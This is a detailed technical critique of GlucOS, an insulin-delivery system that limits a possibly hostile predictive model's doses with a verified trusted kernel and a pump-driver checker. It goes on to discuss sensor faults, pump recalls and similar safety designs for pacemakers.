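GlucOS provides a weaker guarantee than most of the others because it limits insulin, not glucose. But that limit does not depend on a forecast, so an error in predicted glucose cannot cause the BioKernel to let the model deliver six extra units instead of three.

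The drawback is that the allowance is the same however close the patient is to danger. The model can deliver three extra units at a glucose of 90 or 190 if no other check stops it. With the same insulin curve as before, a Simplex module would allow only about one and a half extra units at 90, because any more would take glucose below 70 even with the pump off.

GlucOS could use both checks. After applying the dose limit, the BioKernel could simulate delivering the resulting dose and then turning the pump off, and reduce the dose further if glucose would fall below 70. This would need only the insulin curve and patient settings that the reactive safe model already uses. The two extra units before dinner at a glucose of 110 would still pass. An attack that waited until glucose was 90 would be much less effective than under the dose limit alone. If a change in the patient's insulin sensitivity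 made the simulation wrong, the dose limit would still cap the extra insulin.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest another combination, in which a system corrects individual bad commands but switches to the simple controller when the problem is more serious. The GlucOS limit only corrects commands, so a hostile model can repeat its attack every night. The BioKernel could instead disable a model that keeps reaching the limit. The threshold for doing so would be hard to choose, because the BioKernel often fell back on the safe model's command even with Bob's apparently benign network. Zheng and colleagues also caution that calibrating a threshold by testing provides evidence about how a system behaves, not a formal guarantee.

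They identify a deeper limit that applies to every method in the table. Some safety properties depend on future behaviour, such as whether the person will eat dinner, or on physical states that no sensor can observe, such as the person's current sensitivity to insulin. No monitor can check these properties directly. The trusted software has to assume a value for insulin sensitivity, and if that value is wrong, its calculations can be formally correct and still allow a dangerous dose.

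## When the trusted part is wrong about the body or the sensor

The dose limit compares the predictive model with the reactive safe model, so any error in the safe model also shifts the limit. The safe model depends on two settings that no device measures directly, the patient's insulin sensitivity and basal rate, and on a sensor whose readings it does not check. GlucOS separately checks for sudden changes in the body, using the biological invariant, and warns the user when glucose is heading too low. Neither the check nor the warning gives much protection against an inaccurate sensor.

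### A correct dose before a jog

Suppose the person who eats dinner at seven has a glucose of 160 mg/dL at 5 pm. One extra unit of insulin, at 50 mg/dL per unit, should bring it down to the target of 110. Both models output that extra unit, so the dose limit does not reduce it. At six, the person jogs for an hour, which doubles their insulin sensitivity.

Glucose is then at 149. Over the next hour, one unit of basal insulin acts, along with a third of a unit from the 5 pm dose. At the usual sensitivity, this insulin would lower glucose by 67 mg/dL while the liver added 50, and the person would finish the jog at 132. At double the sensitivity, it lowers glucose by 133, and they finish at 66, which is hypoglycaemia. (These figures use the same insulin curve as the worst-case calculation for the dose limit, and assume that the liver's output stays the same.)

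Turning the pump off at the start of the jog would raise the final glucose level by only about 9 mg/dL, because most of the insulin acting during that hour is already under the skin. The jog also doubles insulin sensitivity, so the three units that the dose limit allows ahead of the safe model can lower glucose by up to 300 mg/dL instead of 150.

### Comparing the expected and observed change

The biological invariant checks for such changes by testing the BioKernel's predictions. Every five minutes, the BioKernel calculates how much glucose should have changed over the past half hour, given the insulin that acted, and compares this with the observed change. In the October 2025 revision, Venugopalan and colleagues require that the expected change minus the observed change not exceed 30 mg/dL. If it does, glucose is falling much faster than expected from the settings, and the BioKernel shuts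 off automatic insulin.

The expected change follows from the same balance that governs dosing:

expected change = insulin sensitivity × (basal rate × time − insulin absorbed)

The basal rate multiplied by the time is the insulin that would exactly offset the liver's glucose. If the body absorbs more than that, glucose should fall. The BioKernel cannot measure absorption, so it has to work it out from its dose records:

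insulin absorbed = insulin on board at the start + insulin delivered − insulin on board at the end

The person starts the first half hour of the jog with 2.80 units of insulin on board, including basal insulin. The pump delivers another 0.50 and 2.63 remain at the end, so the body has absorbed 0.67 units. Of these, 0.50 offset the liver's glucose. The expected change is therefore 50 × (0.50 − 0.67), a fall of about 9 mg/dL. The sensor shows a fall of 42, from 149 to 107. This is 33 mg/dL more than expected, which breaks the rule, so the BioKernel shuts off insulin at 6:30.

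By the end of the jog, the shut-off has left the person's glucose only about 2 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise have been. The safe model would probably have stopped the basal flow anyway, since the readings were dropping with insulin still on board. But the shut-off also stops the predictive model, which could otherwise have used its allowance to deliver insulin even when the safe rate was zero.

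The invariant can also detect a pump needle that has hit a vein. Insulin then enters the blood directly, and a dose meant to act over several hours acts within minutes. The check should detect the steep fall in glucose within half an hour. By then, the dose that caused it has had most of its effect, so the check again helps by stopping the next one.

### Errors that the invariant misses

A hostile model can overdose the patient without violating the invariant. If it delivers three extra units of insulin, the BioKernel includes them in its calculation and predicts a steep fall in glucose, and the measured fall matches the prediction. The invariant detects wrong settings, but only the dose limit and the shut-off threshold deal with wrong doses.

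It can also miss a wrong setting if the error takes effect slowly. Suppose the child's glucose falls by 60 mg/dL per unit, but a parent has entered the adult figure of 30 in the BioKernel itself. At a reading of 200, the safe model orders three units when one and a half would be enough. Even when the insulin acts most strongly, glucose falls only about 15 mg/dL more per half hour than expected, which is half the threshold. With a basal rate of 0.3 units per hour, the child's glucose would reach the low 60s after about four hours, even if the safe model stopped the basal flow half an hour after the dose.

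Food can also hide a change in insulin sensitivity. If the person jogs after dinner and the meal adds 50 mg/dL in the first half hour, glucose rises slightly instead of falling by 42. The invariant holds until digestion slows and glucose starts to drop, with the insulin for the whole meal still active.

Venugopalan and colleagues designed the GlucOS invariant to take no action when glucose is higher than expected. The user may only have eaten, and if the user has become less sensitive to insulin, the harm comes slowly. This is sensible for dosing, since extra insulin in response to a misread meal could be dangerous. But the invariant also does not react to a blocked or dislodged pump tube. The pump then reports insulin that never reaches the body, and the safe model counts it as on board and holds back further doses. GlucOS could at least warn the user when glucose stays well above its expected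 level for longer than a meal could explain.

### The allowance for measurement error

The rule is about the body's true glucose, but the BioKernel has only sensor readings. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that each reading is within 10 per cent of the true value, and that the pump's dose records are accurate to 1 per cent. To be safe, the check uses the largest fall consistent with those errors. Leaving out the small pump error, the condition for continuing to deliver insulin is:

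expected change ≤ (0.9 × reading at the end) − (1.1 × reading at the start) + 30

If the readings meet this condition, the body's true glucose has also met the original rule, apart from a small rounding error, so every true violation fails the check. The preprint wrongly states the converse, that a failed check proves a true violation. If glucose is steady at 160, as expected, the right-hand side is 144 − 176 + 30, or −2, while the expected change is zero. The check therefore fails even though the body's glucose has not changed.

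False alarms are therefore the price of catching every real violation, and the price rises with glucose:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Extra fall in the readings that the check tolerates (mg/dL per half hour) |
|---|---|
| 80 | 14 |
| 110 | 8 |
| 150 | 0 |
| 200 | None; the readings must come out 10 higher than expected |

At 200, the check would withhold insulin from someone who needs it and whose body is behaving normally. In an earlier version of the preprint, Venugopalan and colleagues warn that stopping insulin can be dangerous when glucose is high and too little insulin is on board.

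The allowance is so large because it covers a possible swing in the sensor's error from 10 per cent too low to 10 per cent too high within half an hour. But two readings taken that close together from the same sensor usually err in the same direction, so a limit on how fast the error can change would remove most of the false alarms.

In another respect, the assumption is too generous. The earlier version gives the average error of the Dexcom G7, one of the two sensors that GlucOS supports, as 8.2 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third of readings are off by more than 10 per cent. The machine-checked proof of the invariant holds only for readings within the assumed bounds.

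The published formula for the expected change also appears to contain a mistake. It adds the insulin delivered and subtracts the increase in insulin on board, so more absorbed insulin would mean higher glucose. Reading the result as a fall instead of a rise corrects those two terms but makes the basal term wrong. The mistake carries over into the final check, which counts only 1 per cent of the insulin delivered. For the person in the example, with glucose steady at 110 and the pump delivering exactly the basal rate, the check as written requires an insulin sensitivity below 16. Theirs is 50, so the BioKernel would shut off their insulin needlessly. An app that did this would be almost unusable, so the mistake is probably in the write-up and not in the software that Bob runs.

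The published check would still be wrong with its signs corrected, because it divides by the term in brackets. With the right signs, that term is negative whenever surplus insulin is acting, and dividing by a negative number reverses an inequality. The check would then give the wrong answer in the situation it was designed for. The condition given above avoids this because it contains no division.

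### What happened in daily use

Venugopalan and colleagues did not test the invariant in simulation, because existing simulators keep each patient's physiology fixed. But researchers could adapt simglucose to double a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity for an hour. They could then count how many episodes of low blood sugar the invariant prevents, which they cannot determine from the results of daily use.

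Those results come from Bob, between 29 May and 27 August 2024. The BioKernel recorded about 1,600 violations, which the preprint gives as 9.0 per cent of the time. These figures are inconsistent, because 90 days contain 25,920 five-minute cycles and 1,600 is about 6 per cent of them. Failed cycles are too rare to explain the gap. In slides for a seminar in October 2024, Venugopalan and colleagues give the same number of violations "over a 2 month period", which would make it about 9 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the data cover about 60 days, though nothing in the preprint confirms this.

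On either count, violations of the rule totaled between one and a half and a little over two hours a day. Most were brief. Only 49 runs lasted 30 minutes or more, and the longest lasted 65 minutes, well short of the two hours after which GlucOS stops automatic dosing. This is encouraging for usability, because frequently handing control back to the user would undermine the automation. It also means that nobody has seen the handover in real use.

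The team reviewed one week of the data with Bob and found that exercise had caused all five of that week's longer violations, so the invariant does respond to the kind of change it was designed for. The causes of the shorter violations, which make up more than half the total, are unknown. Venugopalan and colleagues state in the earlier version that the thresholds worked for Bob "without any false positives", but a review of five episodes, with no independent measurement of his insulin sensitivity, is too little evidence for that claim.

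The figures probably also describe an older rule, because they already appear in the earlier version, where the threshold is 30 mg/dL per hour and the check makes no allowance for sensor error. The later rule permits the same gap in half the time, so it is twice as tolerant of a steady discrepancy, although the allowance for sensor error tightens it again. It is unknown how often the revised check would have stopped Bob's insulin.

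### Fallback states

In the earlier version, if the difference was below the threshold, the BioKernel raised the glucose target by up to 10 mg/dL, for example from 90 to 100, so that it dosed a little more cautiously. If the difference was larger, it shut off insulin. In the October 2025 revision, Venugopalan and colleagues leave small changes to the safe model, which already adapts to them, and describe the following states for larger problems.

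| State | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model, under the dose limit | Normal operation | Any of the problems below |
| Reactive safe model alone | A missing sensor reading | Enough new readings for the predictive model |
| Automatic insulin off | A violation of the biological invariant | The check passes again within two hours |
| Manual dosing | Too many missing readings | A new reading, which restarts the safe model |
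| Manual dosing | A faulty pump driver, or a violation lasting over two hours | The user switches automation back on |

The safe model interpolates missing readings for gaps of up to about 30 minutes. After that, the estimates are too uncertain to dose from. The two-hour limit on violations comes from clinical guidance on exercise for people with type 1 diabetes. One appendix describes a stricter rule, under which any violation switches the user to manual dosing. Bob had 49 long violations in one summer and would have had to restart the system every couple of days under that rule, so he probably uses the version with the two-hour delay.

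Manual dosing can sometimes endanger the patient. Venugopalan and colleagues write that it "poses no threat" because it supplies only the minimum insulin a person needs to live, which presumably means the basal rate. But during the jog, basal insulin alone lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL per hour, even after counting the glucose the liver releases. If a violation lasts two hours, the switch to manual dosing would also restart basal insulin after a period with none, when the patient may still be unusually sensitive to it. The pump cannot stay off for good, but the safety of the switch depends on the user noticing the alert that comes with it.

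### Alerts and the six students

People usually reverse low glucose quickly by eating sugar, but they can do this only while awake and alert. After that, someone else has to help, for example by giving emergency glucagon. An early warning is valuable, but sensor makers' apps sound an alarm only when glucose is already low. GlucOS fits a straight line to recent readings, extends it 15 minutes ahead, and alerts the user if it crosses the low-glucose threshold. On the jog, glucose falls by about 1.4 mg/dL per minute. With the threshold at 70 mg/dL, the alert would sound at about 6:45, about 12 minutes before the runner's glucose reached that level.

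Six university students with type 1 diabetes tried the alerts for two months in the summer of 2024. They kept their existing sensor alarms and did not use GlucOS to deliver insulin. Their average time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent, or from about 39 to 23 minutes a day, and it fell for every student. If the alerts had no effect and each student was equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of all six improving would be 1 in 64.

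Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something other than the alerts may have caused the improvement. The study had no control group, and the students filled in weekly surveys and met the researchers monthly, which may have made them pay more attention to their glucose. It also ran over the summer, when students' meals, sleep and exercise may differ from term time. Venugopalan and colleagues call the drop of 1.1 points substantial because participants in a leading trial of automated insulin delivery improved by 0.9. That trial was randomized and lasted six months, so the comparison provides little evidence about the alerts' effect.

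The first version of the alerts had no settings because the researchers wanted the software to balance safety against annoyance. When they let the six students choose the threshold and how often an alert repeats, five changed the defaults and the sixth was happy with them. Users learn to ignore alerts that irritate them, so this flexibility probably improves safety even if some people choose a later warning.

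Participants also said that they trusted the alerts more once they understood how the prediction worked. The alert software, called BeaGL, fits a straight line to four or five readings, and the students valued that simplicity. CITRIS, the University of California research institute that funded the project, describes BeaGL as using machine learning to anticipate changes in glucose (*Seed Award project transforms glucose monitoring with AI*). Fitting a line to so few readings counts as machine learning only in the loosest sense.

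The study tested ordinary glucose lows, not attacks or sudden changes in the body. An alert should work the same way whatever makes glucose fall, but it cannot help someone who sleeps through it. It also depends on the sensor, as does every other part of GlucOS.

### When the sensor is wrong

In November 2025, Abbott warned users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about three million sensors in the United States. By then, Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. People who believe a false low reading may eat unneeded sugar or skip insulin they need.

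GlucOS works with Dexcom sensors, so this fault did not affect it. But the Libre 3 was also an approved device from a major manufacturer, and Venugopalan and colleagues assume that sensor errors stay within standard bounds because the sensors are approved.

If a sensor always reads 60 mg/dL too low, the controller holds the displayed value at 110 while true glucose settles at 170, which is above the target but still in range. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the display again shows 110, but true glucose is 50. The dose limit makes no difference in either case because both models receive the same false readings, and the other checks help only slightly more.

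| Sensor fault | Effect on dosing | Biological invariant | Low-glucose alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readings | Falls back to the safe model, then to manual dosing | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Always 60 too low | Too little insulin | Does not react, because the changes look normal | False alarms |
| Drops suddenly by 60 | Too little insulin | Shuts off insulin for about half an hour | Probably a false alarm |
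| Always 60 too high | Too much insulin | Does not react, because the changes look normal | Sounds far too late |
| Jumps suddenly by 60 | Too much insulin | Takes no action, by design | Does not sound |

GlucOS handles missing readings well, but plausible false readings are much harder to handle. When a reading drops suddenly, the invariant detects that something is wrong but responds by withholding insulin, which the patient may need. This does little harm if the cause is temporary, such as the user lying on the sensor in their sleep. Withholding insulin would add to the harm if the sensor read low for a long time, as the faulty Libre 3s could. An alert would then prompt the user to eat sugar, which would raise their glucose further.

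The most dangerous false low is a reading that stays low whatever the true glucose does. Suppose the sensor is stuck at 60 mg/dL. The BioKernel's shut-off threshold keeps the pump off, and true glucose climbs. After about three hours, so little insulin is active that the BioKernel predicts a rise of nearly 20 mg/dL every half hour. The stuck reading does not rise, so the check with the error allowance fails. Two hours later, GlucOS alerts the user and switches to manual dosing. By then, true glucose has risen by about 150 mg/dL. Without the allowance, the basic rule would never trigger, because the liver adds only 25 mg/dL per half hour and its threshold is 30.

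GlucOS has no comparable protection against a sensor that reads too high. The alarm in the sensor maker's app does not help, because it uses the same readings. The replay tool does not help either, because it recalculates each dose from the logged values, so every dose would appear correct. A limit on how fast glucose can plausibly rise would catch a sudden jump, but not an error that was present from the start or grew slowly.

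Catching those errors requires a second measurement. The simplest is a fingerstick blood test, which the BioKernel could request before a large correction or when the sensor readings and the dose records disagree for long. A second sensor would allow a comparison every five minutes, but it would double the cost and put another device on the body. If the two sensors disagreed, the BioKernel could not determine which was wrong, but it could stop automatic dosing and request a blood test. The second sensor should come from a different manufacturer, because two from the same faulty production line might be wrong in the same way.

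## Proving the trusted code and guarding the path to the pump

All the protections in GlucOS depend on correct arithmetic in the BioKernel. If it omits two units of insulin from its total, the reactive safe model and the dose limit both use the wrong number. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore formally verified the functions that calculate and limit doses, which means they proved mathematically that the code meets a written specification. They also built a checker between the pump's driver and the pump, so that the pump receives the dose the BioKernel approved.

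### What a proof covers

A function's specification consists mainly of a precondition, which states what must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it finishes. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, tries to prove that the code satisfies the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition.

One of the verified functions calculates how much of a past dose fell within a given period, which the BioKernel needs to know to work out insulin on board. Suppose the pump ran at four units per hour from 6:30 to 7:00, delivering two units, and the BioKernel needs the amount delivered after 6:50. Ten of the 30 minutes overlap, so the answer is two-thirds of a unit:

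insulin in the period = units in the dose × overlap ÷ length of the dose

Venugopalan and colleagues describe the conditions in prose. In simplified form, they are:

- **Precondition:** the dose is not negative and lasts longer than zero seconds.
- **Postcondition:** the overlap is between zero and the length of the dose, and the result follows the formula.

Together, these guarantee that the result is never negative and never larger than the dose. The proof covers every possible time, whereas tests would cover only the times a programmer chose, such as 6:50.

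Dafny also makes the programmer handle inputs that could cause a division by zero, because it rejects any division unless it can prove that the divisor is not zero. Venugopalan and colleagues found a bug of this kind. If a user entered the same start and end time for a basal rate, the dose lasted zero seconds and the BioKernel could divide by zero. On a phone, zero divided by zero usually gives "not a number", a value that never counts as greater than any other. A later line of code that caps rates at the maximum could therefore let it through.

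### The nine bugs

Venugopalan and colleagues verified 31 conditions across eight functions. Three apply the dose limit, check the final rate and decide on micro-boluses. The other five track past insulin. They found nine bugs, seven of which allowed insulin commands with invalid parameters. For example, users could specify a negative dose, or one that ended before it began. The other two bugs were cases of missing error handling.

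A negative dose could be harmful even though no pump can take insulin back out. If the BioKernel had recorded a dose of minus two units, it would have underestimated insulin on board by two units. The reactive safe model could then have set the dose two units too high, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL in the person who eats dinner at seven.

The researchers had expected most of the bugs to be in the core algorithms, but they place all nine in "peripheral components such as user settings". Other developers could miss similar bugs if they verify the control algorithm but neglect the code that reads a start time. However, "peripheral" understates the importance of some of these bugs. Two were in functions directly involved in dosing. One function returned a wrong upper bound for the total insulin dose, and the micro-bolus function could produce a negative amount.

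In the June 2024 version of the preprint, Venugopalan and colleagues sort the same bugs differently, into three invalid ranges, four functions that broke their own postconditions and two cases of missing error handling. One of the four postcondition failures was at least partly a fault in the specification, because the conditions for calculating delivered insulin were incomplete. Neither version states whether Bob was already using the buggy code to dose insulin.

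### From the proof to the phone

The BioKernel is written in Swift, which Dafny cannot read, and no tool translates between the two. Dafny can generate code in some other languages, but Venugopalan and colleagues needed Swift to build a complete iPhone app. They therefore translated the functions into Dafny by hand, line by line, keeping the same names. They wrote unit tests for each function in both languages and corrected the Swift code to match the verified version.

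The proof applies only to the Dafny copy of the Swift code. Suppose the copy sets the pump rate to zero when glucose is at or below the shut-off threshold of 80 mg/dL, but the Swift code does so only when glucose is below it. The pump would then keep delivering insulin at a reading of exactly 80, and the unit tests would reveal the difference only if one of them used that value. Whenever a programmer changes a verified function in Swift, someone also has to update the copy and repeat the proof.

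In the 2024 version, the team instead verified the functions in Dafny and then ported them to Swift. In both accounts a person did the translation, so the proof does not rule out translation errors. The languages may also treat numbers differently. Dafny's standard real numbers are exact, whereas Swift's usual decimal type rounds and includes a "not a number" value. The rounding is far too small to affect a dose, but a proof about exact numbers would not cover "not a number".

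The proof also covers only a small part of the trusted code. Venugopalan and colleagues write that GlucOS moderates doses with 25 lines of verified Swift, about half a per cent of the BioKernel's 5,100 lines. The eight functions together probably exceed 25 lines, but the code for storage, screens and communication still depends on ordinary testing and review.

This unverified code can undermine the verified functions by calling them with bad inputs. Dafny checks that callers meet a function's precondition only if the callers are also written in Dafny, and most of the BioKernel is not. The function that checks the final pump rate works only if every command passes through it and the stored settings are intact. If a user accidentally sets the maximum rate to 40 units per hour instead of 4, the function will allow 40 and still meet its specification.

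A proof cannot show that the specification is right. Venugopalan and colleagues report proving the check behind the biological invariant, yet the published formula for the expected change in glucose appears to have a sign error. If the Dafny specification used the same formula, Dafny would have treated it as a definition and proved the check against it. The other apparent mistake, dividing an inequality by a number that can be negative, should have made the proof fail unless a precondition excluded negative values. The formula that Venugopalan and colleagues verified may differ from the one in the preprint.

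The published conditions also apply to each function separately, and none limits the total insulin from all sources over several hours. They therefore do not rule out micro-boluses adding to the three extra units that the dose limit allows. In the 2024 version, Venugopalan and colleagues write that they also verified the transitions between automatic and manual dosing, and found cases where the system could enter an unsafe state and deliver excessive insulin. None of the nine listed bugs matches this description, and the October 2025 revision does not list the transitions among the verified components.

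Even this partial verification is unusual. Nazzal and colleagues reviewed 20 search results on artificial pancreas security and found only one paper that used formal methods. That paper analysed mathematical models of two control algorithms, a patient, and an attacker who intercepts messages on the way to the pump. The work of Venugopalan and colleagues is much closer to the code that controls a real person's doses.

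They could do so because the part they chose to verify is small. The main dosing function in OpenAPS has 90 branch statements in its 1,192 lines. If every branch could independently go either way, there would be about 10²⁷ paths through the function. Many of those paths cannot occur, but a proof would still have to rule them out. GlucOS avoids this work by verifying the limit on the model instead of the model, so Bob could switch from a neural network to rules like those in OpenAPS without anyone having to prove the rules correct. The 25 lines do a much simpler job than the 1,192 because they only limit a dose that other code has calculated.

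### Checking the driver's messages

Once the BioKernel has approved a dose, the command still has to pass through the pump driver. GlucOS uses OmniBLE, an open-source driver for the Omnipod DASH pump. At 14,500 lines, it is almost three times the size of the BioKernel. It sets up new pumps, handles alarms and errors, tracks doses, and does several of these things at once, which makes it hard to verify. GlucOS checks its messages instead:

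1. The BioKernel registers a command, such as "deliver 2 units", with the checker and sends the same command to the driver.
2. The driver turns the command into a message for the pump and passes it to the checker.
3. The checker compares the message with the registered command.
4. If they match, the BioKernel encrypts the message and sends it to the pump over Bluetooth.

The checker has to read the message before it is encrypted, so in the 2024 version Venugopalan and colleagues moved the driver's encryption and Bluetooth code into the BioKernel. This adds far less to the trusted base than moving the whole driver would. The checker also intercepts the pump's dose records on their way back, because if the driver hid a two-unit dose, the reactive safe model could order it again.

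If the driver adds or changes an insulin command, the checker rejects everything the driver sends from then on and switches the user to manual dosing. It does the same if no message arrives within one second, which it treats as a dropped command. Automatic dosing resumes only after the user chooses to trust the driver again.

The checker also treats duplicate commands as attacks. If a user requests three units and the driver sends the command twice, the pump delivers six, and the extra three could lower the example person's glucose by 150 mg/dL. Some drivers resend commands after a communication failure, and the checker cannot easily tell these retries from an attack. Venugopalan and colleagues chose not to use automatic retries, which OmniBLE does not use anyway.

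Commands that cancel insulin need special treatment. Suppose a user means to enter two units but enters 20, and no setting blocks the dose. The DASH delivers a bolus at about 1.5 units per minute, so the full dose takes over 13 minutes. If the user notices after one minute and cancels, they have received only about 1.5 units. But if the driver drops the cancellation, the pump delivers the other 18.5 units, which could kill them. Blocking the driver's later messages would not help, because the pump already has the command for the full dose.

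In this case, the checker sends the cancellation itself, then rejects further commands from the driver. The pump delivers about 0.025 more units during the one second the checker waits to detect the dropped message. To keep the trusted code simple, Venugopalan and colleagues let the checker itself issue only two commands to the pump, one to cancel a dose in progress and one to suspend all delivery.

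OmniBLE also sends some cancellations on its own. When the BioKernel sets a new temporary rate, the driver first cancels the old one if its records show that the old rate is still running. The checker could not predict when this would happen, so the researchers changed OmniBLE to send the cancellation every time.

### How well the checker works

To test the checker, Venugopalan and colleagues attached a DASH pump to a stuffed animal and modified OmniBLE to add, drop and change insulin commands. The checker detected every manipulation, though they do not report how many they tried. They also logged a week of messages while a person used GlucOS with the normal driver, and all the driver's commands matched the BioKernel's.

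A week contains about 2,000 dosing cycles, so this is reasonable evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't rule them out. Even if the system averaged two false alarms a week, about one week in seven would have none. Each alarm would stop automatic dosing, possibly overnight, until the user intervened. The one-second limit seems the most likely cause of such alarms, because iOS may slow the BioKernel down when it runs in the background.

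The checker ignores messages about pump setup and alerts, on the grounds that users would notice any tampering. Users would probably notice if the driver shut down their pump, but they would be much less likely to notice if it switched off an alert, such as the low-insulin warning, because they would have no reason to expect a sound at that moment.

A hostile driver might also bypass the checker. According to the 2024 version, iOS does not let apps start separate processes in the usual way, so GlucOS isolates both the driver and the predictive model with Swift's type system and the boundaries between objects. Driver code that got around these protections could alter the list of registered commands or call the Bluetooth code directly. The stuffed-animal test did not include such attacks. The checker therefore protects better against a faulty driver than against one whose author knows how GlucOS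 works.

### Attacks on the pump itself

GlucOS assumes that the pump hardware is free of attacks. The October 2025 revision supports this assumption by pointing to the FDA's strict security guidelines for medical devices.

Commercial insulin pumps have repeatedly had security flaws in their wireless communication. In 2011, Li, Raghunathan and Jha eavesdropped on a commercial insulin pump system and sent it unauthorized commands by radio. In 2016, Johnson & Johnson warned users of its Animas OneTouch Ping that the pump and its remote control communicated without encryption, so someone nearby could trigger a dose. In 2019, the FDA warned that attackers could change the settings of some older Medtronic MiniMed pumps, and that Medtronic could not adequately fix the flaw with an update. In 2022, it warned that an attacker could exploit the moment when a pump in the newer MiniMed 600 series pairs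 with another device. The FDA knew of no patients harmed through either Medtronic flaw.

Venugopalan and colleagues write that automated insulin delivery systems should never have an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. Several insulin pumps already have one. None of these entries concerned the DASH, and newer pumps generally have better protection, but regulatory approval, on which GlucOS relies here, has not prevented serious flaws in the past.

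An attacker who could command the pump directly would bypass every check in the BioKernel. Suppose they delivered five units of insulin while the person's glucose was 110 mg/dL. That dose could be enough to lower glucose by 250 mg/dL. If the pump reported it accurately, the BioKernel would count it as insulin on board and stop the basal flow, and the low-glucose alert would sound as the readings fell. But withholding basal insulin could not offset nearly that much in time, so the person would need to eat a lot of sugar quickly.

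### Recalls for software faults

Ordinary mistakes have caused more documented harm than attacks. Nazzal and colleagues note that studies of medical device recalls often find software faults among the causes. Two recent insulin pump recalls involved phone apps, and GlucOS might not have prevented either fault.

In late 2023, Insulet warned users about the bolus calculator in its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones. If a user changed a suggested dose and typed the decimal point first, the app did not record the point, so ".5" became 5 units. For the person in the example, the extra 4.5 units could lower glucose by 225 mg/dL. This error resembles the invalid parameters that Venugopalan and colleagues found, but five units is a valid dose, so a check for negative or out-of-range values would miss it. The pump-driver checker would also miss it, because the command sent to the pump would match the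 one the app registered. Formal verification could catch the error if someone specified that the stored number must equal the number on the screen, but reading typed numbers is not among the eight functions verified in GlucOS.

The other recall, in 2024, involved the iPhone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 pump. One version of the app crashed repeatedly, and iOS kept restarting it. Each restart caused more Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. By mid-April 2024, the FDA had counted 224 injuries and no deaths.

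Tandem's automatic dosing runs on the pump, so the app could cause this harm without sending a wrong dose. Much like the statistics apps in GlucOS, it was outside the part that calculates automatic doses, but it used the same pump battery. The GlucOS checker compares insulin commands and does not limit how often the phone connects to the pump. To prevent a similar failure, the trusted Bluetooth code would also have to limit connections, and the pump would have to be able to refuse them when its battery ran low.

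## Which other devices could be divided this way

Insulin delivery has five features that make it possible to keep the predictive model outside the trusted computing base. Another device would need the same features, or something to make up for any it lacked:

- A simple controller can treat the patient safely without the model. In GlucOS, this is the reactive safe model.
- The trusted part can measure what it needs to know about the body, here with a glucose sensor.
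- Treatment comes in small amounts that the trusted part can limit, such as fractions of a unit of insulin.
- Harm develops slowly enough to interrupt, as it usually does after too much insulin.
- The patient survives the fallback, which for an insulin pump is the basal rate.

Insulin delivery does not fully meet all five conditions, because the sensor can be wrong and the pump cannot remove insulin. Venugopalan and colleagues emphasize the simple controller most. Even a device that meets all five conditions should not run just any model. Hobbs and colleagues regard a safety filter as adding to confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

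| Condition | Pacemaker | Opioid pump | Brain stimulator | Defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller safe alone | Yes, pacing at a minimum rate | Yes, fixed doses with a waiting time | Yes, constant stimulation | Partly; it gives some needless shocks |
| Trustworthy measurements | Usually | Often disturbed by loose sensors | Faint signal, but fixed limits do not depend on it | Usually; a broken wire can imitate a deadly rhythm |
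| Small, bounded actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for shocks |
| Harm slow enough to interrupt | Yes if pacing is too fast, no if it stops | Usually, within minutes | Usually | No |
| Survivable fallback | Yes, if it is reliable | Yes, stopping the drug | Yes, constant stimulation | None that is harmless |

### Pacemakers

A pacemaker sends a small electrical pulse to the heart when the heart does not beat in time. At a minimum rate of 60 beats per minute, it waits one second after each beat and sends a pulse if it has not sensed another. The mLab research group at the University of Pennsylvania names two basic unsafe states, one in which the heart's main pumping chambers beat too slowly and one in which the pacemaker drives them too fast.

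Many pacemakers also raise the heart rate during exercise, often using a motion sensor. A predictive model might do this better, for example by learning to recognize cycling, which moves the chest much less than running does. The model would only suggest a target rate. The trusted part would still time every beat without waiting for the model, because some patients faint after a few seconds without a pulse.

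Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) applied the Simplex architecture to a pacemaker in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*. As in S3A, separate hardware keeps the simple controller working if the complex controller's operating system or processor fails. They tested this by injecting faults into a system that balances a pendulum. For the pacemaker, they only compared the design's safety guarantees with those of an older model, which is much weaker evidence than a fault-injection test.

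*Taming distributed system complexity through formal patterns* (Meseguer, 2014) describes a way to limit the pacing rate itself. A "command shaper", a small program wrapped around the device, checks commands from outside and replaces any that break its rules with safe ones. It sorts pacing rates into relaxed ones, which the patient can tolerate indefinitely, and stressed ones, which need a time limit and a rest afterwards. In Meseguer's example, the minimum is 60 beats per minute and anything above 100 is stressed. The shaper also limits how quickly the rate changes, since a drop from 100 to 60 within one second would be unsafe.

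The shaper logs past rates, much as the BioKernel records past insulin. Sun (2014), in *Formal patterns for medical device safety*, proved that the shaper enforces its rules and tested it in emulation. A physician still has to choose the right numbers for each patient, which the proof does not cover.

A hostile model could exploit the assumption that relaxed rates are safe indefinitely. It could always request 100 beats per minute, giving a patient who would otherwise be paced at 60 up to 57,600 extra beats a day without breaking a rule. That could cause chest pain in someone with narrowed arteries, or weaken the heart over weeks. A daily limit on extra beats would prevent this, just as the GlucOS dose limit restricts extra insulin. The limit would have to allow a long walk, but not a whole night at 100 beats per minute.

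Real pacemakers show how much depends on the fallback. The FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* notice on Boston Scientific's Accolade family describes a backup called Safety Mode, which starts after three power-on resets within 48 hours. The device cannot leave this mode, so a surgeon has to replace it. While in this mode, the pacemaker may also sense the heart only between the tip of the wire and the pacemaker's metal case. This wider circuit picks up more signals from the chest muscles, and if the pacemaker mistakes them for heartbeats, it withholds its pulses.

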